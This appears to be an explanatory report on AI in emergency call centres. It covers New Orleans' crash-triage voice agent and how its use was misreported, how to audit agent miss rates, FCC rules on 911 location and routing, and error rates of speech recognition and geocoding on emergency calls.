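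More call centres are adopting AI voices, though all of those described here keep people on their 911 lines. Toronto's police service, the main example outside the United States, adopted the technology used in San Diego early in 2026, according to GovTech. In October, Brown County, Wisconsin, replaced the phone menu on its non-emergency line, which receives about 160,000 calls a year, with the virtual assistant AVA, and its director promised that staffing would not change (WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026)). Salt Lake Valley's centre scheduled its launch for 4 December, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

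### New Orleans puts AI on the 911 line

New Orleans is the exception, for calls about road crashes. Karl Fasold, the city's 911 director, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings 20 or more calls. During rush hour these calls formed a queue, and someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind them. In June 2023, the Orleans Parish Communication District (2023), which runs the 911 centre, announced a tool from Carbyne for such surges.

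The tool has been in use since that autumn, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). It answers a 911 call only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash the centre already knows about. The voice names the service and asks whether the caller is ringing about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. After a "yes", the voice says that 911 knows about the crash, asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells everyone else they may hang up.

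This system is much simpler than the agents on non-emergency lines. The agency told Fox News that it is not a large language model and cannot end a call, send a unit or decide how urgent a call is. The agency trained it on local 911 recordings so it could handle New Orleans accents and street names. It does not explicitly tell callers that they are talking to AI, although the voice is obviously artificial, according to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

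Few people outside the city noticed any of this until an article in the *Shreveport Times* began to spread in August 2026. In *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, Tyler (2026) described a "new tool" the city was testing, although it had been in use for nearly three years. The headline continued "instead of a human". In the text, Tyler explained that callers with a different problem would go to a person, but did not mention the 200-metre limit or the condition that all call-takers be busy.

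The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, and worried residents rang council members and the mayor's office, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Fasold replied in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the reporter had never contacted the agency. The Shreveport Times apologised and rewrote the article on 10 August, according to the agency's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911*. The rewritten article, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), sets out both conditions.

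Estimates of the time saved differ. Fasold estimates that the tool saves call-takers at least two hours a day. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports more than 3,500 "events" triaged in 90 days, with 30% fewer redundant calls among them. It also estimates that diverting six calls about one crash saves up to 16 minutes. If each event is one call, the tool triaged about 39 calls a day and diverted about 12 of them, saving up to about half an hour. Use may have grown since then. Fasold says a person answers 911 calls 90% of the time, and with more than 1,000 emergency calls a day, the remaining 10% would be over 100 calls.

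### A second emergency inside the circle

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares (31 acres). In a dense part of the city, that area includes several blocks of homes, shops and bars, and errors in a phone's position can make callers from further away appear to be inside it. During a busy spell, some of the calls from the area will have nothing to do with the crash.

The rule works well when a caller gives a clear answer. If a woman whose husband has collapsed two streets from the crash says "no", or starts shouting about him, she goes back to the queue. The question delays her by some seconds, but the crash reports ahead of her may have left the queue, and Carbyne reports that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average. When the *Shreveport Times* story spread, one commenter worried about people who pretend to order a pizza because an attacker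 is listening, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Under this rule they would also reach a person, because they would not have answered "yes".

The weak point is that callers can truthfully answer "yes", they are ringing about the accident, and still have something new to report. A driver who saw the crash may now be watching one of the people involved pull out a gun, or a passer-by may notice that a car has started to burn. Their call reaches a person only if they understand the next instruction and stay on the line. If they hang up, nobody rings back, whereas a caller who answered "no" and hangs up in the queue does get a call back. Fasold told Audacy that a call dropped after a "yes" no longer counts as abandoned, which is part of how the tool saves time.

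On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold told a reporter, in an article carried by GovTech, that the AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing both callers to a person, and that the centre had the attack recorded as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. Under the published rule, the agent should have answered only if the centre already had a crash on record nearby. Perhaps someone, such as an officer on the radio, had already reported the attack as a hit-and-run, and the software treated the next calls as repeat reports. Fasold's remarks do not confirm or rule this out. He did not say that the 20 seconds delayed the response.

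The case still shows that the tool relies on the centre having understood the incident correctly. If the record is wrong, the software asks the wrong question of the very people who could correct the mistake. A centre could reduce the danger by keeping the agent off until a crew has arrived and confirmed that the incident is an ordinary crash, but it would then lose some of the benefit in the first minutes, when most people ring.

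Other designs carry more risk. NTIA describes a system that, after an event such as a building collapse, would play recorded safety instructions to everyone calling from the affected area. Without a question about why they are calling, people with a separate emergency have no way to make that known.

### What it would take to show that emergencies are not missed

Fasold is happy to put AI on the city's 311 information line because "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", he told Axios, whereas a mistake on his other service, 911, could kill someone. That reasoning suits a line for questions about rubbish collection, but not a police non-emergency line, which also receives some emergency calls.

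Suppose a centre wants to know how often its agent ends a call that it should have passed on. Staff listen to n calls and find no such miss. If the true miss rate is p, and one call's outcome doesn't affect another's, the probability of finding none is

(1 − p)^n

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of finding no misses in n calls is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If someone had listened to all of Lake County's 35,000 calls and found no misses, the upper limit would still be about 1 in 11,700.

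The last column of the next table applies the limit to a line with 200,000 calls a year, about the size of Jeffcom's.

| Calls audited, with no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Misses a year that the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (a 2% sample of 35,000) | 1 in 233 | 857 |
| 3,500 | 1 in 1,167 | 171 |
| 35,000 | 1 in 11,667 | 17 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But they show why the random 2% sample that the professional associations recommend for checking call-takers is not enough to determine that number. A single miss in 35,000 calls would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 7,400.

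The miss rate per call can also make an agent look safer than it is, because emergencies are rare on these lines. If one call in 200 is an emergency, 35,000 calls contain 175 emergencies. Catching all 175 shows only that the agent misses fewer than about 1.7% of emergencies. Staged calls can measure this share more quickly. If actors make 300 realistic emergency calls, with different accents and background noise, and the agent transfers every one, the upper limit on the share it misses is 1% for emergencies like those in the test.

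An audit also has to check what happened after the call, because a call that sounds successful on the recording may have been misjudged. For example, a man might report a "noise next door" and accept a link to a web form, and police might find a body the next day. A centre can look for such cases by matching each diverted call against later 911 calls from the same number and later incidents at the same address. This would also reveal redials, so the centre could correct its diversion rate. The count has to start again whenever the software changes substantially, as Jeffcom's did in December 2025.

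New Orleans is the only centre named here that appears to have reported an audit of its voice agent. The agency told Fox News that its team reviewed every call the tool handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. If there were about 3,500 calls, the number Carbyne gives for a 90-day period, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 1,167. Errors matter most in calls that ended without a call-taker. If those made up 30% of the total, or about 1,050 calls, their upper limit is 1 in 350, which would mean up to about 12 misses a year at the same volume. The agency says its compliance team continues to audit the tool, but it doesn't appear to have published the audit or any later results.

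There are no known published audits of voice agents on non-emergency lines, and no known confirmed cases of these agents missing an emergency. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are safe, because a centre's records don't show when a caller gives up and drives to hospital.

A fair test would also measure how well the centre performs without the agent. Call-takers miss emergencies too, and no centre in the table has published their miss rate alongside the agent's. Before Salem's trial, a caller with an unrecognised emergency could spend 25 minutes on hold before speaking to anyone. An agent that answers at once but misses a few emergencies might still get help to more people than a long queue does. To make the comparison, a centre could audit a few thousand calls, including abandoned ones, before it switches the agent on.

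## How is a caller located and routed, and what does AI add?

The network chooses a call centre for a mobile 911 call by estimating where the phone is. These estimates have become much better since 2015, mainly because carriers now use the satellite and Wi-Fi positioning built into phones. AI can help more once the caller starts talking, when software can try to work out a place from a phrase like "the flats behind the old cinema". Very few tests of such software on emergency calls have been published.

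### Finding the phone

A carrier knows which cell tower is handling a call, and usually which sector, the slice of the surrounding area that one of the tower's antennas covers. A sector may cover a few blocks in a city, but in open country it can stretch for miles, which is too imprecise for an ambulance crew.

The phone can locate the caller better by timing signals from navigation satellites and comparing nearby Wi-Fi networks with a database of known ones, and it may use other sensors too. Apple's version for emergency calls is Hybridized Emergency Location (HELO), and Google's is Emergency Location Service (ELS). Carriers used this kind of hybrid positioning for 17% of 911 calls in 2017 and about 80% in 2022, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), which draws on data from six test cities. In Europe, phones use Advanced Mobile Location (AML), which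 switches on the phone's positioning when someone dials 112 and sends the result to the emergency services by text message or over the internet.

Extra satellites can also help, though the improvement may be small. In May 2026 the FCC let T-Mobile use Europe's Galileo satellites alongside GPS for 911 calls, as AT&T had been free to do since 2020. In T-Mobile's laboratory tests, accuracy with both systems was about the same as with GPS alone or better, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2026).

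Each estimate comes with a radius and a confidence level. A radius of 40 metres at 90% confidence means that, over many such calls, the phone should be within 40 metres of the reported point nine times out of ten. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the share of phones within r metres of the point is

1 − e^(−r² / 2s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the error along any one direction. The 90% radius is then about 2.15 times s, and the radius that contains half of the phones is about 1.18 times s. The same estimate could therefore carry the label "40 metres" or "22 metres", depending on the confidence level. Carriers must use 90% when they give these figures to a centre that asks for them, according to eCFR's *911 Service*, the online text of the FCC's rules as of August 2026.

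Height is harder to use. Carriers send it as height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth that leaves out hills and doesn't match sea level. If a phone reports 52 metres and the ground there is 31 metres above the ellipsoid, the phone is 21 metres above the ground, or seven storeys up at three metres per storey. The rules allow an error of three metres, which would put the caller on the wrong floor. APCO told the FCC that few centres have the resources even to explore how to use these heights, although the subtraction is simple and the US Geological Survey provides free terrain data.

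Crews would much rather have a "dispatchable location", the FCC's term for a street address plus the flat, suite or similar detail needed to find the caller. Carriers planned to supply this from a national database of indoor Wi-Fi hotspots and beacons, but abandoned the project in 2020 because of problems with testing and a lack of outside participants. Since January 2022 they have had to provide a dispatchable location whenever it is technically feasible. In 2025 the FCC found that very few mobile calls came with one.

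### Why calls reach the wrong centre

For decades, calculating a phone's position took too long to be useful for routing, so carriers programmed their networks to send each 911 call to the centre assigned to the tower that first picked it up. When a tower in one county picks up a call from a neighbouring county, the call goes to the wrong centre even though the equipment is working as designed. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, Rosenworcel (2024), then chair of the FCC, recalled visiting the 911 centre in downtown Little Rock, Arkansas, where staff showed her that a 911 call from a mobile phone inside the building would go elsewhere.

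ATIS, a telecoms standards body, estimates that tower routing sends 12% of mobile 911 calls to the wrong centre, according to the FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024). That would be about 19 million of the 158 million mobile calls that authorities reported for 2022. NENA estimates 23 million a year. Misrouting is worst along boundaries, around large bodies of water and where many centres lie close together. Intrado, which supplies 911 routing, put the rate in Palm Beach County, Florida, at 11% or more overall and as high as 20–50% along the boundaries between centres.

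These figures are rough. According to NPSTC's *Parties Weigh in on Ways to Address Misrouted 911 Calls*, APCO pointed out that centres track transfers differently, and that two calls from the same spot can connect through different towers and reach different centres.

A call-taker who receives a misrouted call has to find out where the caller is and then transfer the call. People in the field usually put the delay at about a minute, though one network operator gave a range of 15 to 90 seconds for the transfer itself. In 2020, 16-year-old Fitz Thomas drowned in the Potomac, which separates Loudoun County, Virginia, from Montgomery County, Maryland. Calls from the Virginia bank reached both counties, and efforts to work out where he was added to the delay in sending help. In Denver in 2022, a stray bullet killed Ma Kaing outside her home. According to news reports cited by the FCC, four calls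 from her family and neighbours went to a neighbouring centre, and three of the callers hung up after waiting minutes on hold.

The FCC projects that routing calls by the phone's position will save 13,837 lives a year. The projection assumes that responses become a minute faster, so it is much less certain than the exact number makes it seem.

### What the FCC requires

The table gives the main federal rules for carriers, as they stood in August 2026.

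| Subject | Requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Use the phone's own position if it is available in time and its 90% radius is no more than 165 metres; otherwise use the best location available | November 2024 for national carriers, May 2026 for smaller ones |
| Horizontal accuracy | Provide a dispatchable location, or a position within 50 metres, for 80% of mobile 911 calls | 2021 for national carriers |
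| Height | Where carriers use height instead of a dispatchable location, get within 3 metres for 80% of calls from phones that can measure it | Across the country since April 2025 for national carriers, a year later for smaller ones |
| Dispatchable location | Provide it whenever technically feasible | January 2022 |

The 165-metre limit is a compromise, because a stricter limit would send more calls back to tower routing and a looser one would accept more positions that might be on the wrong side of a boundary. Before the rule, each national carrier had its own limit. AT&T used 165 metres and could route over 80% of its mobile 911 calls by position. T-Mobile used 300 metres, and more than 95% of its estimates qualified. Verizon used 200 metres.

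In March 2025 the FCC proposed making carriers send height above ground as well as height above the ellipsoid. It also proposed requiring each height technology to pass its tests separately in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas, so that good results in one could not hide bad results in another. The August 2026 text still requires only height above the ellipsoid, plus the floor number if the carrier has it.

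With Next Generation 911, the carrier uses the phone's position to send the call to the right regional network, which then routes it to a centre. In July 2024 the FCC set the rules for delivering calls to these networks, and in June 2026 it adopted an order on their reliability, together with further proposals. By August, emergency response organisations were urging the FCC to let 911 authorities lead in connecting state systems, instead of imposing separate federal tests, according to Law360's *911 Providers Push FCC For Uniform Next-Gen Framework*.

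### One call near a county line

Suppose a man finds his neighbour unconscious in a garden 60 metres inside East County, but the tower that picks up his call belongs to a sector assigned to West County. With tower routing, West County's call-taker asks for the address, realises it is in East County and transfers the call. East County's call-taker then has to check the address again.

With location-based routing, the outcome depends on how precise the phone's estimate is. If the border is straight and errors follow the bell curve described above, these are the chances that the estimated position falls in West County:

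| 90% radius of the estimate | Chance that it falls in the wrong county |
|---|---|
| 40 metres | Less than 0.1% |
| 100 metres | 10% |
| 165 metres | 22% |
| 300 metres | 33% |

An estimate that only just meets the FCC's limit would send this call to the wrong county about one time in five, but tower routing would do so every time. The 300-metre estimate does not meet the limit, so the carrier may either use it anyway or fall back on the centre of the tower's sector. Using the estimate is better here, because it is right two times out of three.

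AT&T, which finished its national rollout of location-based routing in June 2022, estimates that 10% of all mobile 911 calls on its network took a better route and so needed no transfer. If AT&T's misroute rate had been close to the national estimate of 12%, most of its misroutes would have disappeared. Inside Towers' *FCC Votes to Require Carriers to Use Location-Based Routing of 911 Calls* reports that FCC staff expected a similar effect nationally, with misroutes falling from 23 million to a little over 3 million a year.

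Counts of actual transfers are less consistent. After T-Mobile introduced location-based routing at three early sites in Texas, transfers fell by roughly 4–5% at two centres and rose by less than 1% at the third. If those counts included other carriers' customers, whose routing had not changed, they understate the effect. T-Mobile also reported up to 40% fewer transfers in some areas. It said that at least one 911 authority had asked another supplier to suspend location-based routing because it led to more transfers, but gave no details.

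The reports that the FCC requires won't show how many misroutes remain. Carriers had to report 30 days of routing data from the test cities, but the categories record only the routing method used for each call. A call misrouted because its estimated location fell just across the border would still count as location-based routing that met the accuracy threshold.

### Where inference begins

None of this requires AI, if AI means software that interprets language, though suppliers and agencies often apply the label to ordinary location tools. The NTIA fact sheet lists geofencing, or treating calls from a marked area differently, among its AI case studies. Checking whether a phone is inside a known boundary is simple geometry, as with the 200-metre rule in New Orleans.

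AI can help work out a location from what a caller says. The software has to transcribe the words, pick out those that describe a place, match them to a map and choose between the possible matches. Each step can introduce errors that carry over into the next.

Transcription software is particularly prone to errors with numbers. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found that off-the-shelf systems had the most trouble with specialised words such as digits and "robert", the code word for the night shift. Models trained on police radio made fewer of these mistakes, and more of their errors involved words such as "a" and "the". Radio audio differs from telephone audio, but the finding suggests that software may also get house numbers wrong in emergency calls. If it transcribes 1415 Elm Street as 1450 Elm Street and both addresses exist, the map will accept the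 wrong one.

The next step is to find the address in the transcript. *Named Entity Recognition for Address Extraction in Speech-to-Text Transcriptions Using Synthetic Data* (2024) describes software that does this for businesses updating customers' postal addresses. Its developers warn that transcribed addresses can be very noisy and vary in format. Emergency calls are probably harder, since callers are more likely to shout, break off or correct themselves. Small error rates also add up. If software got the house number, street and town each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right only 86% of the time.

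Many callers don't give an address. *Auto311* (2023), which describes an automated system for non-emergency calls, gives the example of "the McDonald's at Charlotte Pike". The system highlights such phrases but does not check them against a map. Standard tools for extracting locations have trouble with places that take several names to describe, according to *Geo-knowledge-guided GPT models improve the extraction of location descriptions* (2023). For example, they might extract two separate streets from "the corner of Elm Street and Fifth Avenue" and miss the corner. For disaster response, the same paper suggests that a location is good enough if responders who go there can find the victims with reasonable effort.

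Language models can interpret a whole phrase, but the tests so far are a poor guide to how well they would work on 911 calls. *LLM-Assisted Crisis Management* (Otal and Canbaz, 2024) proposes a model that extracts the location and other details from the audio of a 911 call for the dispatcher. Its datasets consisted of 500 tweets about an earthquake in Turkey and more than 25,000 messages about other disasters. Such messages are typed, so they don't contain a call-taker's interruptions or the noise of a bad line. In its fact sheet, NTIA promises accurate transcription of addresses but gives no error rate.

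### From words to a point on the map

A geocoder is a program that turns an address into coordinates. *MESSY STREETS* (2026) tests geocoders on addresses copied word for word from websites, including incomplete and non-standard ones. It measures separately whether a program returns any location and whether that location is right. Nominatim, one of the programs, failed on some valid addresses because they included details such as a suite number or a country's name in another language. The researchers examined 20 of the failures by hand, and every address worked once they corrected the text. A call-taker therefore shouldn't assume from a failed search that the caller invented the address. A wrong match is more dangerous than a failed search, which at least prompts the call-taker to ask another question.

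*ReaGeo* (2026) replaces the usual chain of steps with a language model that converts a description directly into a geohash, a short code for a rectangle on the map. Training rewards the model based on how far its answer is from the true location. Its developers want it to handle vague or relative descriptions, which many callers give. A call centre would also need the model to indicate reliably when its answer is uncertain, because a misunderstood description could still produce a precise-looking rectangle.

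Software can locate a caller more accurately by combining her words with her phone's position. Suppose a speech recogniser gives a 60% chance that she said "Mill Street" and a 40% chance that she said "Hill Street". The phone's estimated position, with a 90% radius of 165 metres, is 250 metres from the Mill Street address and 100 metres from the Hill Street address. Under the same bell curve, that estimate is about 85 times as likely if she is at the Hill Street address as if she is at the Mill Street one. Multiplying that by the speech recogniser's odds for Hill Street, 40 to 60, raises its probability from 40% to 98%.

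The calculation assumes that the caller is at the emergency. If she is on Hill Street and can see smoke coming from a house on Mill Street, the software will replace the right address with the wrong one and rate the wrong one as nearly certain. The same problem occurs over a greater distance when a daughter calls about her father in another town. The call-taker can often catch the error by asking whether the caller is at the address now, but will be less likely to ask if the screen already shows a 98% match.

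### Matching reports of the same incident

AI can also help decide whether two callers are reporting the same incident. Ho and Zaslavsky (2026), in *SentinelAI*, describe a system that compares each new report with existing incidents and calculates

score = a × time + b × place + c × meaning

Each of the three terms measures how close the new report is to the incident, and the weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. The meaning term compares the text of the descriptions. If the best score reaches a threshold, the system links the report to the incident with that score. Otherwise it opens a new incident.

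The table shows three invented calls a few minutes after a crash, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| New call | Time | Place | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver reports the crash | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| A man has collapsed in a shop beside the crash | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Someone reports the crash but names the wrong junction | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

No threshold gets all three calls right with these weights. At 0.6, the system links the collapsed man to the crash. At 0.8, it correctly keeps him separate but opens a second incident for the third call, which could send a crew to an empty junction. For a call centre, the wasted trip is usually the lesser harm, which favours a high threshold. Ho and Zaslavsky leave the setting to each agency. They illustrate the design with a flood in San Diego County, but the example is too small to show how often the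 system would link the wrong reports.

Their system keeps every report as a separate record, so staff can still see what each caller said if a link turns out to be wrong. Separate records also matter when the reports are genuine duplicates. *Auto311* gives the example of a caller who rings back about an aggressive driver to add that the car is a blue Toyota. Its developers conclude that a system should not skip or cut off calls just because they appear redundant.

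### When the position or address is wrong

A precise position can be out of date. An older part of the FCC's rules allows up to 30 seconds after the caller dials for a position to arrive, and a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 870 metres in that time. A phone may also send a position calculated before the call. The radius describes how accurate the estimate was when it was made, so a 20-metre circle can surround a stretch of road that the car left 30 seconds ago. Call-takers need to see the time of the estimate as well as its radius.

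A wrong address in the dispatch software affects every later step, from the choice of units to the crew's directions. If another caller then gives the correct address, a matching tool may treat the call as a separate incident because the two places are too far apart. Software that fills in the address automatically could make such errors harder to notice, since call-takers have little reason to doubt a complete and correctly spelled address. The design that Ho and Zaslavsky describe stores the coordinates, the caller's description and a measure of confidence together, so staff can use them to check the address.

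Centres could also have the software compare the address with the phone's position and warn the call-taker if they are far apart. In the bell-curve model, a phone would be more than twice the 90% radius from its reported point only once in 10,000 calls. An address further away than that probably means the caller is elsewhere, the position is old or the address is wrong, any of which would justify a question from the call-taker. Real errors don't fit the model as neatly, because signals bounce off tall buildings and databases of Wi-Fi networks go out of date. A centre would therefore need to test the warning on its own past calls, comparing the recorded address with where the crew found the patient, before deciding how large a gap should trigger it.

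## How accurate are machine transcription and translation on emergency calls?

The best speech recognition systems make about four errors per 100 words on standard tests, but they do much worse on speech that resembles an emergency call. In one test, 15 systems got 44% of spoken street names wrong on average. No emergency call centre appears to have published an error rate for its own live transcripts or translations. The evidence comes from simulations, ordinary phone calls and recordings made in quiet rooms.

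### From the caller's voice to the incident record

The phone network compresses the caller's voice, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. If the caller isn't speaking English, a translation program translates that text. A language model may then summarise the conversation, and some products copy details into the dispatch software. In this design, only the speech recognition software has access to the sound.

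A Spanish-speaking caller who says "no respira" means that someone isn't breathing. If the speech recogniser misses the short first word, the translation program receives only "respira", which it correctly translates as "he is breathing". The summary then describes a patient who is breathing, and the call may get a lower priority. Testing the translation or the summary separately would not reveal the problem, because both match the text they were given.

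Several American centres use the first steps of this chain. Metro Nashville has had live transcription since June 2024, according to CISA, and Fairfax County is adding transcription and translation, according to NTIA. In Britain, the speech recognition company Speechmatics claims that all ambulance calls "run through Voice AI infrastructure" (*What the UKs Emergency Services Can Teach Startups About AI*). This does not establish whether anyone reads a transcript during the call.

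### Why emergency audio is hard

Traditional telephone audio cuts off most sound above about 3,400 hertz. People can still follow a conversation, but much of the difference between "s" and "f" is gone. According to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, three commercial systems in 2020 had word error rates of 16.5–19.2% on 50 real customer service calls, compared with 10.2–11.6% on a standard set of recorded phone conversations. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* (2022) reported a far worse result, with machine transcripts of its telephone recordings averaging only 180 words, compared with 337 for human transcripts.

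Background noise increases transcription errors, some kinds more than others. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six transcription systems on 99 German emergency conversations mixed with four kinds of noise at five volumes. Noise from large enclosed public spaces, such as train stations, caused the most errors, while indoor chatter had little effect. The voices were synthetic, so the test could not cover crying or shouting.

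Machine transcription can miss important sounds that aren't words. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) reports that collections of speech used to train recognisers routinely leave out "nonverbal" audio, so a transcript may give no sign that the caller is gasping. A frightened caller may well answer "Is he breathing?" with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh". In tests described in the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), Google and Amazon systems got these sounds wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them.

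When several people are talking, the software also has to work out who said what. If a call-taker asks "He's breathing?" and the software drops the question mark and attributes the words to the caller, the transcript wrongly shows the caller saying that the patient is breathing, even though every word is correct.

### What word error rate misses

Researchers usually score a transcript by comparing it with one that a person has carefully checked. The word error rate is

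(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words replaced by others, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of words actually spoken.

A transcript with a lower word error rate can be more misleading than one with a higher rate. If a caller says "he is not breathing" and the software writes "he is now breathing", one word in four is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%, but the meaning is reversed. If another caller says "um, he is, he is not breathing" and the software writes "he's not breathing", four of the seven spoken words are missing and one has changed. The word error rate is 71%, but the transcript keeps the caller's meaning.

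A system's measured error rate also depends on the scoring rules. Kili Technology describes a comparison in which changing the rules cut one system's error rate from 10.18% to 6.43% on the same audio. Even two careful human transcribers disagree on 4.1–4.5% of words in telephone conversations, so small differences between the best systems mean little.

A better measure for call centres would count the details that determine the response, such as the address, who is hurt, symptoms, drugs and weapons, along with any "no" or "not" attached to them. The table compares two imaginary systems on a 200-word call with eight such details.

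| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced, missing or added words | 20 | 8 |
| Word error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Critical details wrong | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

System B would win a standard comparison, but a call centre should choose System A.

Researchers have built parts of such a measure. Moser and colleagues calculate a separate error rate for diagnoses, procedures and drug names, because changing "intravenously" to "intramuscularly" matters more than losing an "and". Their list is designed for ambulance paperwork and leaves out everyday phrases a call centre would need, such as "no pulse" and "short of breath". Tholly, Wottawa and colleagues grade errors on four levels of severity in *A Benchmark of French ASR Systems Based on Error Severity*.

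For number plates, *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) counts how many characters someone would have to change to correct the answer. A plate with one wrong character can still help police find a car, but the same approach would be dangerous for house numbers, because one wrong digit can send a crew to a different building.

### What recent tests found

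Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) give the most detailed recent account of the errors themselves in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. They used a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, to transcribe five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The speech came from existing recordings, in which each man spoke into his own microphone in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, where the software wrote something other than what the man had said, and 88.5% of these lost the original meaning.

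About half of the substitutions made no sense, which gives a reader some warning. Just over a quarter were more dangerous because they fitted the sentence and sounded like the original but changed its meaning. At the same rates, a three-minute call of 450 words would contain about 45 errors, including seven of this kind. Not all seven would matter, but in one recording the software transcribed "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that".

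People who check a machine transcript against the recording often miss errors, because reading the transcript changes what they hear. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even with good audio. The researchers, who are trained in phonetics, also missed errors in their own first rounds of checking, and they had much more time than a call-taker does.

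Two tests used conversations closer to emergency work. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 models on 480 simulated conversations between bystanders and emergency medical technicians. Two mid-sized versions of Whisper made fewer errors than three Google services. However, the error rate for a whole conversation did not always predict the error rate for symptoms well.

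*EgoEMS* (2025) compared how well four models transcribed ten recordings of emergency crews. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5, had a word error rate of 31%, even with instructions that explained the medical setting. The paper calls this "high reliability and quality". That description may be fair for a first draft that researchers will correct by hand, but a live call needs greater accuracy. Newer models may do better, though ten recordings are too few to show small improvements.

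#### Street names

The 44% figure comes from *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* by Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026). They asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by the name of each of 29 San Francisco boulevards, and accepted any spelling that sounded right. The largest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong. In a short sentence like this, the other words give the software almost no clue to the name.

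Telling the models to expect an address barely helped. When the researchers supplied the full list of 29 names, the models that accept such instructions still averaged only 76% accuracy. A centre can load its own street names into the software, but a county has thousands, many of which sound alike.

Searching a map for a transcribed location corrects some misspellings but returns the wrong place for others. Zhou and colleagues entered a small Whisper model's transcripts into Google Maps. When the search found a place, it was an average of 1.26 miles from the right one for people whose only primary language was English, and 2.4 miles for the others.

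#### Accents, age and disability

Across all 15 systems, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on street names was 64% for participants whose only primary language was English and 46% for the rest, although all of them could read and speak English. Extra training on fewer than 1,000 computer-generated recordings improved results for the second group by nearly 60% relative to the original model, so part of the gap can be closed with little extra data.

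Group averages can hide large differences between speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested five systems on 100 recordings from each speaker. Error rates were below 1% for an American woman, about 8–14% for a woman whose first language was Arabic, and 3–5% for a man with the same first language. A centre that tests its software on two or three volunteers with an accent could therefore get a misleading result.

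Training for local speech can also introduce errors. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), which covers public services in the United Kingdom, models adapted to regional accents recognised some place names that the standard model got wrong, but made mistakes that it avoided. A small amount of training data from the right field may also not be enough. RescueSpeech, a model adapted with under two hours of German rescue conversations, did badly in the test by Moser and colleagues.

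There is less evidence on age and disability, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of accuracy by age or speech disability on real emergency calls. Zhou and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but only four of their 78 participants were 60 or older. In the 2022 study of missing words, the word error rate on app recordings was 45% for patients and 17% for healthy people. Seattle's fire department received a warning about accents and disabilities in a 2019 memo, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

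A bad transcript can also affect how staff see the caller. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* cites research in which transcription errors lowered readers' opinions of the speaker and what the speaker said. A supervisor who reads a garbled transcript may think the caller was confused or drunk.

*TRIDENT* (2025) proposes a system for callers with Caribbean accents that uses transcription confidence scores to help prioritise calls. If the score is low and the caller sounds distressed, the call moves up the queue for a person to answer. Calls from calm callers who describe something urgent also move up. The design depends on reliable confidence scores, which a centre would have to check separately for each accent.

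### Text that nobody spoke

A speech recogniser picks words that match the sound and that usually go together. When the sound is unclear, it can rely mostly on which words usually go together and produce a fluent sentence that the caller never said.

Harrington and colleagues could not make out 69 passages in the recordings they used. The software supplied words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking the gaps. A human transcriber would normally write "unintelligible" for such passages, so the reader knows to listen again. The software also skipped an 11-second stretch of about 50 words and transcribed one 15-word utterance twice.

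Invented sentences are rarer. Kili Technology cites a study in which about 1% of Whisper transcripts contained them, and 38% of those inventions were harmful in some way. At that rate, a centre that takes 1,000 calls a day would get about ten transcripts a day with invented sentences, about four of them harmful. The rate may be different for emergency calls, because they contain more silence and noise than most recordings.

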